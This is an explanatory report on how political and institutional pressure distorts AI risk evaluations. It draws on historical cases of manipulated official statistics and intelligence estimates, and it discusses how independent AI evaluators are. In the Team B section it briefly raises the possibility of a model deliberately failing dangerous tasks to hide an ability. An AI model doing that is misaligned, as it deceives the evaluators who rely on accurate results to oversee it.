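# How political and institutional pressure distorts forecasts and evaluations of AI risk

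## What counts as distortion, and who reports on AI danger

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) test their models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems, and publish part of what they find. Nonprofit groups, government offices and forecasters publish tests and predictions of their own. Executives and legislators use these documents to decide which models to release and what rules to write, so many people have reason to prefer one answer to another. A company with a finished model would like mild results, while an organisation that raises money by warning about AI may benefit from alarming ones. Statisticians, intelligence analysts and engineers have worked under similar pressures for decades, and how they responded is a guide to how reporting on AI might go wrong.

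An *evaluation* is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do, or of the safeguards around it. Testers might set the model a fixed series of tasks and count its successes, or spend a week trying to provoke it into harmful behaviour, which is called red-teaming. A *threshold* is a level of capability or risk at which a law or a company's own policy requires somebody to act, for instance by adding safeguards or holding back a release. A *risk report* is a document in which an AI company argues how dangerous its models are and why. Its conclusions depend on test scores and a good deal of assumption. METR (2026), a nonprofit that studies advanced AI agents, reviewed part of a risk report by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, and described that part as an argument about catastrophic risk from models automating research and development.

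*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) sets out the usual stages of risk management: planning, identifying risks, analysing them, comparing them with agreed criteria, and reducing them. The criteria for how much risk is acceptable belong in the planning stage, before anyone has measured anything, since someone who sets them after seeing the results can choose them to get the conclusion they want.

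### One analyst, three reasons for saying 10%

Suppose an analyst in an AI testing office believes a new model has a 30% chance of causing a serious accident within five years, but she reports 10%.

In one version of the story, her director orders her to change the figure. *Pressure* is any reward, penalty or dependence that leaves people worse off for reporting one conclusion than another. Here it is the penalty for disobeying. *Distortion* is the gap between what people reported and what the same people would have reported, from the same evidence, without the pressure. In her case the gap is 20 percentage points. Curlee (2026) describes in *What They Want to Hear* how, as a junior analyst in Baghdad in 2005, she printed a briefing from which a general had just deleted the graph of rising attacks. Yet she thinks such orders are perhaps the rarest form of pressure, and the easiest to recognise.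 Pillar, who wrote *The Perils of Politicization* after 28 years at the CIA, agrees that they are uncommon and adds that they often fail, because they are so plainly improper that analysts feel entitled to refuse.

The same distortion can happen without an order. Suppose the analyst has read the minister's speeches and seen a colleague lose a post over an unwelcome forecast, so she writes 10% without being asked. This is *self-censorship*, which means softening or dropping a finding because you expect a bad reaction. The distortion is still 20 points, but there is no memo for an investigator to find. Pillar thinks most political influence on intelligence works this way, through analysts' awareness of what their leaders want to hear. The penalty can be as small as a cutting remark or exclusion from the next meeting, and each unwelcome report makes the next one riskier to send. Curlee writes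 that people who see colleagues dismissed learn to stay silent without being ordered to.

In the last version, the analyst reports 10% because every colleague says 10%. Whether this is distortion depends on what she believes when she signs. If she still believes 30% and says 10% to avoid being the only one to disagree, her report is distorted, and the pressure comes from her colleagues. Pillar counts conventional wisdom as a source of politicised analysis because anyone who contradicts it faces a heavier burden of proof. Everyone in the office may even privately believe 30% while assuming the others believe the 10% they report, which social psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. But if her colleagues' reasons persuaded her to lower her own estimate to 10%, there is no distortion. If the colleagues are wrong, she now shares their mistaken assumption, which can do just as much damage as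 distortion but needs a different remedy. Protecting her from dismissal would not help, because she already reports what she believes.

Honest error isn't distortion either. An analyst who misreads the evidence, believes 10% and reports 10% is mistaken, but she is reporting what she believes. Open advocacy isn't distortion because readers know to discount it. For example, a company might hire her to make the best case for release, and she might sign a brief that says so. It would become distortion if somebody presented that brief as her own estimate.

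*Politicisation* is the distortion of an analysis to suit the policy or interest of those in power. Some writers on intelligence define it more broadly. In SMU's *Joshua Rovner on Iraq and the Politics of Intelligence*, Rovner, a political scientist, calls it the manipulation of intelligence to reflect policy preferences, and he includes analysts who slant findings to match their own views. *How Do I Deal With Politicization?* quotes a still broader definition from Jack Davis, a former intelligence officer, which includes conspicuous disregard for sound method even without a motive. That seems too broad, because it covers both careless analysts, who need training, and frightened ones, who need protection.

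An accusation of politicisation is weak evidence that any occurred. Warner (2019), in *The Use and Abuse of Intelligence in the Public Square*, points out that politicians sometimes make the charge to gain an advantage in a policy debate. He also discusses the suspicion that analysts lean towards pessimism, quoting Henry Kissinger's complaint that CIA analysts "ran few risks in making pessimistic forecasts" about Vietnam, while an optimistic forecast that proved wrong could hurt them badly. The invented analyst would also distort her forecast by 20 points if she believed the risk was 10% but reported 30% because missing a disaster would end her career and a false alarm would do her no harm.

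Pressure can distort an analyst's stated confidence as well as her estimate. Rovner argues that politicisation leads analysts to present patchy evidence with unrealistic certainty, because a hedged estimate doesn't help people who want to win an argument. An analyst who would have said "somewhere between 10% and 50%" but instead reports "10%, high confidence" hides both her uncertainty and her best guess.

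### Where pressure enters an estimate

Pillar compares an intelligence judgement to a sliding lever, which slight influences can move, rather than a switch with two positions. The evidence is often too ambiguous to support a strong argument against the shift. Pressure can shift a judgement at at least seven points, and at most of them nobody has to change what the analyst believes or tell a lie.

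Officials can influence a forecast by choosing the question. If the office asks about the next eighteen months instead of the next five years, the analyst's 30% becomes about 10%, provided the risk stays constant over time. Officials can also ask the same question repeatedly. Pillar notes that when the Bush administration kept asking about links between Iraq and al-Qaida, the amount of material it received left an impression, however fairly the analysts treated each item.

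Changing a definition can have a similar effect. If a third of serious accidents kill someone and the office decides to count only those, the 30% figure again becomes 10%. According to Pillar, American officials in the Vietnam War settled a dispute over enemy strength by defining the total to exclude certain militias and putting the fuller picture in footnotes and back pages.

Pressure can also distort the data and assumptions behind a forecast. A company can share only the tests that went well. An analyst can assume that an untested safeguard will stop two accidents in three, which lowers a 30% risk estimate to 10%. Such assumptions survive because scrutiny is uneven. Pillar describes managers who ask tougher questions about drafts that will annoy their superiors and send those drafts back for more work, while letting agreeable ones through.

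Wording can distort a forecast without changing any numbers. "A serious accident is unlikely" is true whether the probability is 10% or 30%. A sentence that affirms a danger and lists the exceptions leaves a different impression from one that denies the danger and lists the exceptions, even when the two are logically equivalent. Pillar regards presentation as among the areas most open to politicisation, because it lets the analyst placate the reader and still feel that she kept to her judgement.

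Pressure can also change the threshold for action without changing the risk estimate. Suppose a law requires an outside review when the estimated risk reaches 25%. If a lobbyist gets that threshold raised to 35%, an analyst's estimate of 30% no longer triggers a review. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that a draft bill from Anthropic would have government act only on a finding of imminent catastrophic risk, meaning an event that could kill 50 or more people or cause $1 billion in damage. There may be good reasons for a high threshold, but this one would apply to the company that proposed it.

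The last point where distortion can enter is the decision to publish. Suppose the analyst writes 30%, her director shelves it, and the office releases only a colleague's honest 10%. The public picture is then distorted even though every published figure is sincere.

### Bunching

When crossing a threshold has unwelcome consequences, pressure can cause visible *bunching*, the crowding of reported values just on the convenient side of the threshold. For example, if a law required an expensive review of any model with an estimated risk of 20% or more, a comparison of 84 risk estimates from many companies before and after the law might show more of them just below 20% afterward.

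| Reported risk | Reports before the law | Reports after the law |
|---|---|---|
| 10–14% | 24 | 24 |
| 15–19% | 22 | 36 |
| 20–24% | 20 | 6 |
| 25–29% | 18 | 18 |

Before the law, the counts decline smoothly. Afterwards, there are 14 extra reports just under the line and 14 missing just above it, while the counts in the outer bands are unchanged. No single report among the 36 can be proved false, and an investigator can't tell from the pattern alone which 14 shifted.

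It does not prove misreporting either. Some companies may have added safeguards until their models actually fell below 20%, as the legislators hoped. Distinguishing this from misreporting requires a separate measurement of the models in the 15–19% band. The method also needs many reports, and only a few companies build the most capable AI models.

### Four ways to detect distortion

Pillar writes that very few cases of politicisation can be proved, because nobody can show what an intelligence service would have said in a different political climate. Investigators have four partial substitutes for that comparison.

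Readers can compare forecasts with outcomes. Suppose an analyst's office forecasts a 10% chance for each of twenty unrelated dangers, while its staff privately put each at 30%. If the private figure is right, about six of the dangers will occur, though readers expected two. If 10% were correct, six or more would occur only about 1% of the time. But an office whose staff were honest but too optimistic would have the same record, so outcomes can show that forecasts were wrong without showing why. The comparison also needs a series of trials, which may not exist for a catastrophe.

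An independent measurement of the same thing by people with nothing to gain can help reveal distortion. A large gap between the two results is a reason to investigate further, though honest teams using different methods also disagree. Agreement is reassuring only if the second team shares neither the first team's funder nor its assumptions. Kalkar and colleagues warn that the pool of qualified AI evaluators is small, overlaps heavily with company staff and contractors, and shares social circles and schools of thought with them.

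Comparing a published text with its draft or private version comes closest to isolating distortion as defined here, because the same people wrote both texts from the same evidence. If an analyst's draft said 30%, the published text says 10%, and no new evidence or argument arrived in between, little besides pressure could explain the change. Outsiders can occasionally make this kind of comparison for AI reports. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* records that its reviewers had seen a version of Anthropic's report with five passages that the public version lacks. Companies often hold a *redaction right*, the power to remove information from an evaluator's published report, and they may have sound security reasons for using it. A reviewer who has read both texts can judge whether the missing words alter the conclusion. This method misses self-censorship, in which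 a frightened analyst writes 10% even in her first draft.

The other option is to compare reports from before and after a change in the rules, when the evidence has stayed the same. Suppose a new law stops the director from dismissing the analyst, and the next month she reports 30%, up 20 points. That increase measures the old distortion, whether she had been obeying an order or acting from fear. The before-and-after columns in the bunching table use the same logic. Other things may change in the same month, so the comparison is much stronger if it includes a second group of analysts whom the new law does not affect.

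### Who reports on AI danger, and on whom they depend

*Analytic independence* is the power to choose methods, reach conclusions and publish them without the consent of anyone with a stake in the result. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) also require that an evaluator be able to run and repeat its tests and continue its work over time. They rated teams from twelve African AI evaluation projects as partially independent at best when the teams designed their own tests but did not control the computing power, data, funding and model access needed to run them.

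| Who reports | What they produce | Whom they depend on |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Evaluations of their own models, risk reports, thresholds in their own policies | Customers and investors for money |
| Outside evaluators | Tests of companies' models, reviews of risk reports, investigations of incidents | Donors, governments or the companies for money; the companies for access |
| Government testing bodies | Tests of models, standards | Politicians for budget and office; the companies for access |
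| Forecasters | Estimates of how AI will develop and what it may do | Donors and clients for money |

The companies have the strongest position because they hold the models and the records. This lets them largely control what gets assessed, who does the testing, who pays and what the public sees, as Kalkar and colleagues put it. Their policies promise outside testing in loose terms. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, quote Anthropic's "as appropriate" and OpenAI's "when available and feasible". Some laws are firmer, such as the one in Illinois that will require large developers to undergo a yearly audit by financially independent auditors from 2028. California's new scheme for approving verification bodies, however, doesn't require any company to use one.

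An *outside evaluator* is an organisation that assesses the models or practices of an AI company it is not part of. Evaluators disagree about how they should be funded. METR relies mainly on donations and has taken no funding from AI companies, though it uses a significant quantity of free tokens, the units in which companies meter use of their models. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should receive fair payment for their work. In a *client-pays model*, the assessed party selects and pays its assessor. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) observes that many experts hold shares in the leading AI companies, and recommends that lead auditors hold none in the company they audit.

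Even an evaluator with its own funding needs the company to grant access. According to Charnock and colleagues, most outside tests have used an external interface, without access to the company's internal systems. An *embedded evaluator* works inside the company with access to those systems and to staff. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names four such partners (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) and sets terms for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication.

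Government testers depend on politicians for their jobs. The American testing body is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a part of the Commerce Department called CAISI until 2026. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in October of a plan to move three of its senior officials to the White House. A month later, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) found that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Britain's equivalent is the AI Security Institute, which also helps fund METR. Adan and colleagues found that when such institutes tested models jointly, those leading each exercise also ran the models, while Kenya's contributed tasks and translations but had no documented runs of its own.

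Forecasters need less from the companies because much of their evidence is public, but they still need funding. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that researches trends in AI, is unusually open about its funding. Its *Funders* page lists about $48 million since 2022 from one philanthropic funder, Coefficient Giving, including $22.7 million in October 2026. The $48 million is more than nine-tenths of the donations for which the page gives a figure. Adan and colleagues would score grants like these as under the evaluator's own control because the donor cannot withdraw them midway, but a donor can still decline to renew them. Epoch AI has also done contract work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, and it invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI shares, which gives it a financial interest in the industry it measures.

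## Coercion of official statisticians

Rulers have sometimes changed official statistics they disliked or punished the statisticians who produced them. This pressure is more direct than dependence on donors or on a company's goodwill. These cases are useful because outsiders can often estimate the size of the distortion by measuring prices, deficits or growth themselves.

The Soviet census of 1937, taken after the famine of the early 1930s, counted millions fewer people than Stalin's planners had projected. The government suppressed the results and, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator’s GDP Growth Estimates?*, executed the civil servants in charge. The organisers of the new census in 1939 knew what had happened to their predecessors.

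### Argentina's price index

In 2006 inflation in Argentina passed 12% a year, and subsidies and price controls failed to contain it. Alberto Cavallo's *Real Time Inflation Measurement* (2021) shows that officials then tried to find out which shops the statisticians sampled for the consumer price index. With that list they could have pressured only those shops to hold down prices, much as an AI developer who knew a benchmark's questions could train a model to answer only those. In January 2007 the government took direct control of the national statistics institute, INDEC, and fired the people who computed and published the index. Official inflation stayed below 9.7% that year, while expected inflation in surveys reached 30%.

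Private economists began pricing small baskets of goods and found much higher inflation rates than INDEC did. The government replied that their samples were small and unrepresentative, a reasonable objection to small baskets. Cavallo (2013), in *Online and Official Price Indexes*, avoided this problem by using software to record the price of every product on the website of Argentina's largest supermarket, including 781 varieties of milk, every day from October 2007 to March 2011.

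His calculation closely followed official practice. Within each category he took the geometric mean of the daily price changes. If one of two milks rose by 10% and the other did not change, the milk category rose by √(1.10 × 1.00) − 1, or about 4.9%. He multiplied the daily changes together to get an index for each category, then averaged the categories using the weights in the official index. He also built online indexes for Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela, and compared each with official figures for the same kinds of goods.

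| Country | Average yearly inflation, online prices | Average yearly inflation, official |
|---|---|---|
| Chile | 3.00% | 3.19% |
| Venezuela | 27.43% | 29.38% |
| Argentina | 20.14% | 8.38% |

In Argentina the online price index more than doubled over the period, while the official one rose by 35%. Comparisons with other countries make this result convincing. In Colombia online and official inflation both fell from about 8% to about 3% over a year, and in Brazil the two had similar averages, although their timing differed. If online prices generally rose faster than shop prices, or if one supermarket were too small a sample, the method should have failed in those countries too.

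Cavallo then looked for innocent explanations. Prices from a second supermarket, which sold only online and to richer customers, gave similar results, as did those of the 597 products that had been under government price controls at some point. Finally, he rebuilt the basket of basic foods that INDEC used to measure extreme poverty, whose exact composition was public. Its price had risen by 91% by his count and 31% by INDEC's. When striking farmers blocked the roads in March 2008 and food ran short, the basket's price jumped in his data but hardly moved in INDEC's.

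The official inflation rate still rose and fell in step with the online one. Cavallo could reproduce the official series quite well by taking a third of the inflation he observed each day. He infers that somebody was changing the total near the end of the process, where only a handful of employees would see it, because altering thousands of individual prices would have needed many accomplices. This is a good guess based on the shape of the curve. AI risk reports may be vulnerable in the same way, because a large staff can run honest tests while a few people write the overall conclusion.

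The government also distorted the consumer price index, which the public follows, more than the GDP deflator, the price index economists use to separate real growth from inflation. Letting the deflator rise faster than official consumer prices carried little political risk, because few voters follow it. Holding it down as well would have produced real growth above 10% for several years, which nobody would have believed. Even so, the deflator was too low. Using online prices instead, Cavallo estimated that the economy grew 0.5% in the year to March 2011, compared with the official 10%, and that the poverty rate was 25.9%, compared with the official 9.9%.

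He thinks the misreporting went on so long because the government probably meant to hide a rise in inflation that it expected to be temporary, and then found the truth harder to admit each year. Returning to honest figures would have meant announcing that inflation had jumped from about 8% to about 20%. An AI company that understated the risk of one model would face the same problem with the next, since an honest report would show risk rising much more than ability.

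In February 2011 several private economists received official letters that imposed large fines and threatened them with jail if they kept publishing. Most of them stopped. Seven provincial governments, which depended on tax money from the federal government, announced they would stop publishing their own estimates. The government could do little about Cavallo, who collected his data remotely. His website, Inflación Verdadera ("true inflation"), published daily figures based on the methods INDEC had used before 2007.

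Yet Argentina kept publishing false figures. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) had agreed in 2010 to help build a new index, a project that Cavallo thought was mostly a way for Argentina to avoid sanctions. The IMF censured the country in 2013, and Cavallo dates the end of the deception to 2015, the year a new president took office. The new government replaced INDEC's leadership and published a new index in 2016, and the IMF lifted its censure that November. Inflación Verdadera stopped publishing its Argentine index in February 2018.

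Exposure at least limited the harm. In 2011 and 2012 the government raised the minimum wage by about 25% a year, which was far closer to Cavallo's inflation rate than to the official one.

### Andreas Georgiou and the Greek deficit

Argentina's government removed its statisticians in order to publish false figures. In Greece, prosecutors went after a statistician whose figures outsiders had accepted.

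Andreas Georgiou, an economist who had worked at the IMF, became president of Greece's newly independent statistics agency, ELSTAT, in August 2010. By then, "Greek statistics" was a term of abuse. That November he sent a revised deficit for 2009 to Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office. The new figure was 15.4% of GDP, according to bankingnews.gr's *Δικαιώθηκε μετά από 15 χρόνια ο άνθρωπος που «έσπασε» το απόστημα* (2026). Eurostat accepted it and, as Greek Reporter notes, has repeatedly confirmed that he followed the correct procedures. *The Kafkaesque adventure of former ELSTAT president Andreas Georgiou* (2025) points out that successive Greek governments also validated the data.

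Prosecutors pursued him anyway. The gravest charge was that he had exaggerated the danger to Greece's finances, inflating the deficit to force the country into a bailout at an alleged cost of €171 billion (The Economist, *The hounding of Greece’s former statistics chief is disturbing*). This is hard to believe, because Greece agreed to its first bailout in May 2010, three months before he took office. Judges acquitted him, but the Supreme Court annulled the acquittal. They acquitted him again in May 2017, and a year later the Supreme Court annulled that too, which the American Statistical Association (2018) called triple jeopardy. Judges acquitted him a third time in 2019.

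A separate charge was that Georgiou had sent the deficit figure to Eurostat without first submitting it to ELSTAT's seven-member board. The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Georgiou v. Greece* (2023) records that a court acquitted him in 2016, but an appeals court convicted him in August 2017 and gave him a two-year suspended sentence. The judges reasoned that Greek law made the agency as a body responsible for publishing statistics, and that he had made himself a "quasi-one-person executive organ". This was the strongest part of the case against him, since many institutions, with good reason, require more than one person to approve a decision.

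Georgiou relied on the European Statistics Code of Practice, which gives the heads of statistical offices "sole responsibility" for methods and for the content and timing of releases. His reading seems the better one. A board can usefully check how a deficit was calculated, but if it must consent before the figure is published, its members can bargain over the result. AI companies that want a committee to approve their risk reports face the same choice. The committee's comments would help readers, but a veto would give anyone with influence over its members a way to stop the report.

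Prosecutions for slander ran alongside these. One ended in a 2017 conviction for "simple slander", which Amstat News (2023), the American Statistical Association's magazine, explains as making true statements that damage someone's reputation. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in May 2023. The American Statistical Association's *Tentative Justice Won for Greece’s Georgiou* (2021) describes a criminal investigation, begun in September 2016, that also implicated Eurostat officials, outsiders who had checked the figures.

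In March 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled unanimously that Greece had denied Georgiou a fair hearing, because its Supreme Court had rejected his appeal without mentioning his request to refer the meaning of "sole responsibility" to the EU's top court. The human rights court did not decide who was right about the board. It held that Greece should reopen the case if he asked, and he did. The ISI (2025), the international association of statisticians, welcomed the reopening in August 2025. In September 2026 the Supreme Court annulled the conviction. The headline of Il Sole 24 Ore's *Grecia, l’uomo della verità sui conti assolto dopo 15 anni di persecuzioni* (2026) describes the case as fifteen years of persecution.

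The deficit figure stood despite all of this, so under this report's definition it was not distorted. Any damage would show up in later work by other people, because Greek statisticians now know that they could spend fifteen years in court over an unwelcome figure even if it is right and Eurostat backs it.

### The US Bureau of Labor Statistics

American presidents have had less violent quarrels with the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which publishes the monthly jobs report. In 1971 Richard Nixon became convinced that its officials were playing down good news about unemployment. His administration ended the press briefings at which career staff explained the figures. Nixon also had an aide count the Jews among the bureau's senior officials, and the administration then moved two officials out of their posts. Congress responded by calling the commissioner to explain the figures at public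 hearings each month. Nixon interfered with the people who interpreted the figures, but nobody has shown that this changed the figures themselves.

On 1 August 2025 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that the economy had added only 73,000 jobs in July. It also cut its estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000, according to CNN figures cited in The Tribune's *Trump fires Bureau of Labor Statistics Commissioner, citing rigged jobs' numbers*. President Donald Trump ordered the dismissal of the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day, as Lichtenberg (2025) reported in *Trump orders firing of government labor data chief after jobs report*. She had held the post for a year and a half. The Economic Policy Institute's *Firing BLS Commissioner Erika McEntarfer* quotes Trump's explanation that the numbers were "rigged in order to make the Republicans, and ME, look bad."

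Large revisions are poor evidence of rigging. The first estimate for each month comes from a survey of employers, and many of them answer late, so the bureau corrects its figure as the replies arrive. A large correction means the first estimate was wrong, which may call for a better survey. The direction of these revisions also counts against Trump's theory. The original figures for May and June had made the economy look stronger than it was, and someone trying to embarrass the president is unlikely to have started with two months of figures that favored him.

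Jacobson (2025), in *Trump's baseless 'manipulated' data claim in firing BLS chief Erika McEntarfer*, found nothing to support Trump's accusation that the data were manipulated. Some Republicans also objected. *White House Fires Bureau of Labor Statistics Commissioner* (Better Markets, 2025) quotes the Republican senator Cynthia Lummis, who said it was "not the statistician's fault if the numbers are accurate". The Senate had confirmed McEntarfer in 2024 with bipartisan support. According to *Erika McEntarfer, the BLS head fired by Trump, got bipartisan support* (Hussein and Olson, 2025), the senators who voted for her included JD Vance and Marco Rubio, who were Trump's vice president and secretary of state by the time she was fired.

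McEntarfer's deputy, William Wiatrowski, took over temporarily. Trump nominated E. J. Antoni, an economist at the conservative Heritage Foundation who had criticised the bureau, but the White House withdrew the nomination in September. The first jobs report after the firing was worse than the one that had prompted it. It showed 22,000 new jobs in August, according to The Space Coast Rocket's *Trump Fired BLS Chief Over ‘Rigged’ Jobs Report* (2025).

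One month's report is too little to tell whether the firing had any effect. The bureau's career staff were still running the same surveys, and they had good reason to show that they would not give in to pressure. Self-censorship would appear more slowly, perhaps as reluctance to announce a large downward revision or to adopt a method that would make the economy look weaker.

### Checking reported growth against night-time lights

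Cases like these become known because somebody protests, so they are a poor guide to how common distortion is. To study that, economists have turned to satellite data. Growing economies generally give off more light at night, which a finance ministry can't easily fake. Henderson, Storeygard and Weil (2012), in *Measuring Economic Growth from Outer Space*, used this light to improve on official growth figures, chiefly in countries with weak national accounts.

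Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator’s GDP Growth Estimates?*, turned the lights into a test for exaggeration. He compared how much GDP growth democracies and autocracies report for a given increase in light. Suppose the lights of two countries brighten by 10%, and the democracy reports 3% growth while the autocracy reports 4%. With only two countries this could mean anything, since the autocracy might simply have industries that need less light. A pattern across many countries and years is harder to dismiss. In simplified form, Martinez estimated

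reported growth = (a + b × degree of autocracy) × growth in light

and asked whether b was greater than zero. It was. His estimate is that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35%, so that true growth of 4% becomes a reported 5.4%. If that went on for ten years, the economy would look about 14% larger than it was.

Light and output may be related differently in autocracies for reasons other than lying. Galimberti (2017), in *Outer space view of the business cycles*, found that the relationship varies widely between countries, and that models fitted to individual countries tended to forecast better than a single model for all. An earlier version of Martinez's study, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator’s GDP Estimates?* (2017), tested several possible explanations, including differences in economic structure, the quality of the statistical office, urbanisation and access to electricity,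 and none of them explained the gap.

His best reply is that the gap widens when governments have more reason to exaggerate, in years of low growth and before elections. It also widens once a country becomes too rich to qualify for foreign aid, when its government no longer has that reason to avoid reporting too much growth. An innocent difference between economies would have to grow and shrink at the same times, which seems unlikely. The 35% is still an average, though, so it can't show whether any particular government exaggerated.

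Martinez told VOA (2022) that journalists, opposition politicians and freedom-of-information requests help keep democracies honest, but these checks may not fully work. Ho Fai Chan and co-authors used night lights to study democracies alone, and found that overstating growth by about 1% was followed by a rise of about 0.5% in the share of voters who intended to back the government. This result could also arise if satellites miss some growth, such as in office work, because that growth would please voters but look like exaggeration in the data. But if democracies do exaggerate, Martinez's 35% is too low, because he used them as his honest baseline.

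### What protected the figures

In Argentina, the falsification stopped when voters changed the government. None of the technical safeguards stopped it, though several helped people learn the truth.

Legal independence had a mixed record. It let Georgiou send out his figure without asking anyone, and he served his full five years, but it didn't keep him out of court. The American commissioner has a four-year term, but the president can cut it short. A fixed term gives little protection if the person who dislikes the figures can end it. This matters for any government AI tester that, like the American one, is part of a department whose leaders have policies to defend.

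A release calendar can keep a government from suppressing figures. The bureau had to publish on a set day, so the weak July figures were public before Trump could act on them, and all he could do was punish someone. A calendar doesn't prevent an agency from publishing false figures, as INDEC did every month. Published methods don't prevent falsification either, but they make it easier to prove. Because the contents of INDEC's food basket were public, Cavallo could copy it item by item, and the government couldn't blame a difference in method. An AI company that publishes its test procedures in enough detail for others to repeat them also makes it easier to expose false results, and deserves some credit for taking that risk.

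Outside validation worked when the validator had a formal role. Greece had to report its deficit to Eurostat, whose acceptance helped keep the figure in place while the statistician responsible for it was on trial. The IMF could only reprimand Argentina, which kept publishing false figures for more than two years after the censure.

Rival measurements exposed the most, and how well they survived depended on what the people making them needed from the government. The provinces needed federal money, and seven gave up. Private economists living in Argentina could be fined or jailed, and most of them also gave up. Cavallo needed only a supermarket's public website. Outsiders can test a released AI model in a similar way, as long as the company keeps selling them access. An evaluator who wants to examine an unreleased model has to ask the company for access, which leaves her closer to the provinces'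 position than to Cavallo's.

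## Intelligence estimates: political pressure or shared error

Cavallo could expose Argentina's false inflation figures because anyone can record a supermarket's prices, but there is no similar way to check a judgement about what a foreign government intends or what weapons it is hiding. Intelligence analysts work from fragments that honest people interpret differently, and the truth may take decades to come out. An AI company's opinion on whether its model could help someone build a weapon is more like an intelligence estimate than a price index.

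The charge that politicians bent an intelligence estimate has four parts:

1. Leaders wanted a particular conclusion.
2. The analysts knew which one.
3. The estimate moved towards it.
4. It would not have moved without the pressure.

Accusers usually have good evidence for the first part but little for the last, which depends on the comparison that Pillar says nobody can make.

### Counting the enemy in Vietnam, 1967

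In 1967 American commanders were telling the public that they were wearing the enemy down, which made estimates of the enemy's strength politically sensitive. The military command in Saigon put the total at just under 300,000. Sam Adams, a CIA analyst who worked from captured documents, thought the total might be twice that.

Much of the gap came from a disagreement about whom to count. According to a declassified CIA paper, the command counted combat units, their support troops and armed guerrillas. The agency accepted this as a reasonable measure of the combat threat, but wanted to add the self-defence militia and the political organisation because the Americans had to cope with the whole insurgency. The command also had grounds for preferring to drop the militia from its total. Many of its members were part-timers with poor weapons, and earlier totals had included them at an old, low figure,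 so switching to the CIA's much higher one would have looked like a sudden surge in enemy strength.

The cables from that summer strongly suggest that the dispute was about more than method. In August General Creighton Abrams, the deputy commander, warned Washington that if the militia were included in the enemy total, the press would draw "an erroneous and gloomy conclusion". In September the CIA sent George Carver to Saigon to negotiate. *CIA and the Vietnam Policymakers*, the agency's own history of the episode, by Harold Ford, describes a cable in which Carver concluded that General William Westmoreland, the commander, had in effect ordered his staff to keep the total at or below 300,000. As far as Carver could tell, the reason was fear of criticism in the press.

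Within days Carver reached a deal on the command's terms. The November estimate put enemy military strength at 223,000 to 248,000, excluding the militia. The CIA had argued for a much larger number but signed the smaller one with no new evidence to justify the change. The Defense Intelligence Agency had considerable evidence against the command's figures, but it was part of the same military hierarchy and never managed to challenge them.

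The evidence for all four parts of the charge is about as strong here as it ever is. Some doubt remains, because Carver was inferring an order he had not seen, and Westmoreland always denied giving one. Westmoreland sued CBS over a 1982 documentary that accused him of conspiring to hide the true numbers. The historian Edwin Moïse notes that the trial made a huge amount of information public. Westmoreland dropped the suit shortly before the jury would have decided it, after two of his former intelligence officers had testified for CBS.

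The cables are better evidence of distortion than the Tet Offensive, the wave of attacks across South Vietnam in early 1968. Curlee writes that the offensive exposed the suppressed numbers. It certainly discredited the official optimism, but it didn't show how many part-time militia there were.

An AI company could get a similar result without falsifying any tests. Its staff could agree to count a model's success at a dangerous task only when the model needed no hints, which would lower the number of successes. The rule might even be defensible, but it would matter whether they chose it before or after seeing the total.

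### Team B, 1976

During the Vietnam War, officials wanted intelligence estimates to show a smaller threat, but a decade later the CIA came under pressure to show a larger one from the Soviet Union. Critics said the agency had underrated the Soviet nuclear build-up. This criticism had some basis for the 1960s, because American estimates late in that decade had repeatedly forecast fewer Soviet missiles than Moscow went on to build. President Gerald Ford's board of outside intelligence advisers pressed for a second opinion, and CIA director George H. W. Bush agreed to let panels of outsiders see the agency's secret data and write competing estimates.

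Two of the panels examined narrow technical questions about air defences and missile accuracy. The third, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, examined Soviet intentions, and is the one people mean by Team B. The organisers deliberately chose members known to take a darker view of the Soviet threat than the intelligence agencies did. The panel acknowledged this in its report, *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), which the CIA later released.

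Some of the report's criticism was good. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025), which reprints parts of the report with a sympathetic introduction, highlights the complaint that analysts looked at each Soviet weapons programme in isolation. Analysts can miss a plan that they would see if they looked at several programmes together.

The panel's own estimates were poor. It suggested that the Soviet Union might have 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, when the actual number was about 235. It also looked for signs that the Soviets could detect submarines by means other than sound, found none, and suggested that they might already have deployed such a system. This reasoning could not be disproved, because any evidence, or the lack of it, would count as proof of the danger. Evaluators of AI models can make the same mistake. It is reasonable to suspect a model of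 hiding an ability, since it may fail a dangerous task on purpose, but anyone who suspects this ought to be able to name a result that would clear the model.

The panel's report gave prominence to the view that Moscow was seeking the ability to win a nuclear war by striking first. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, re-examined the Soviet missile programme and concluded that even a theoretical ability to do this probably could not have brought the Soviets any political gain, because the outcome of an attack would have been so uncertain and so much of the American arsenal would have survived to retaliate.

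That year's official estimate was grimmer than earlier ones, which raises the question of whether Team B distorted it. Bush attributed the change to new evidence and a reinterpretation of old evidence. Curlee classes the Soviet estimates of the 1970s as a case of indirect pressure, in which nobody gives an order, and thinks this kind is probably the hardest to prove. Pulcini, in *Breaking the ONE*, notes that contemporaries and later scholars have generally judged the episode by Team B's hardline membership. She places it in a longer history of how administrations from Johnson's to Carter's produced these estimates.

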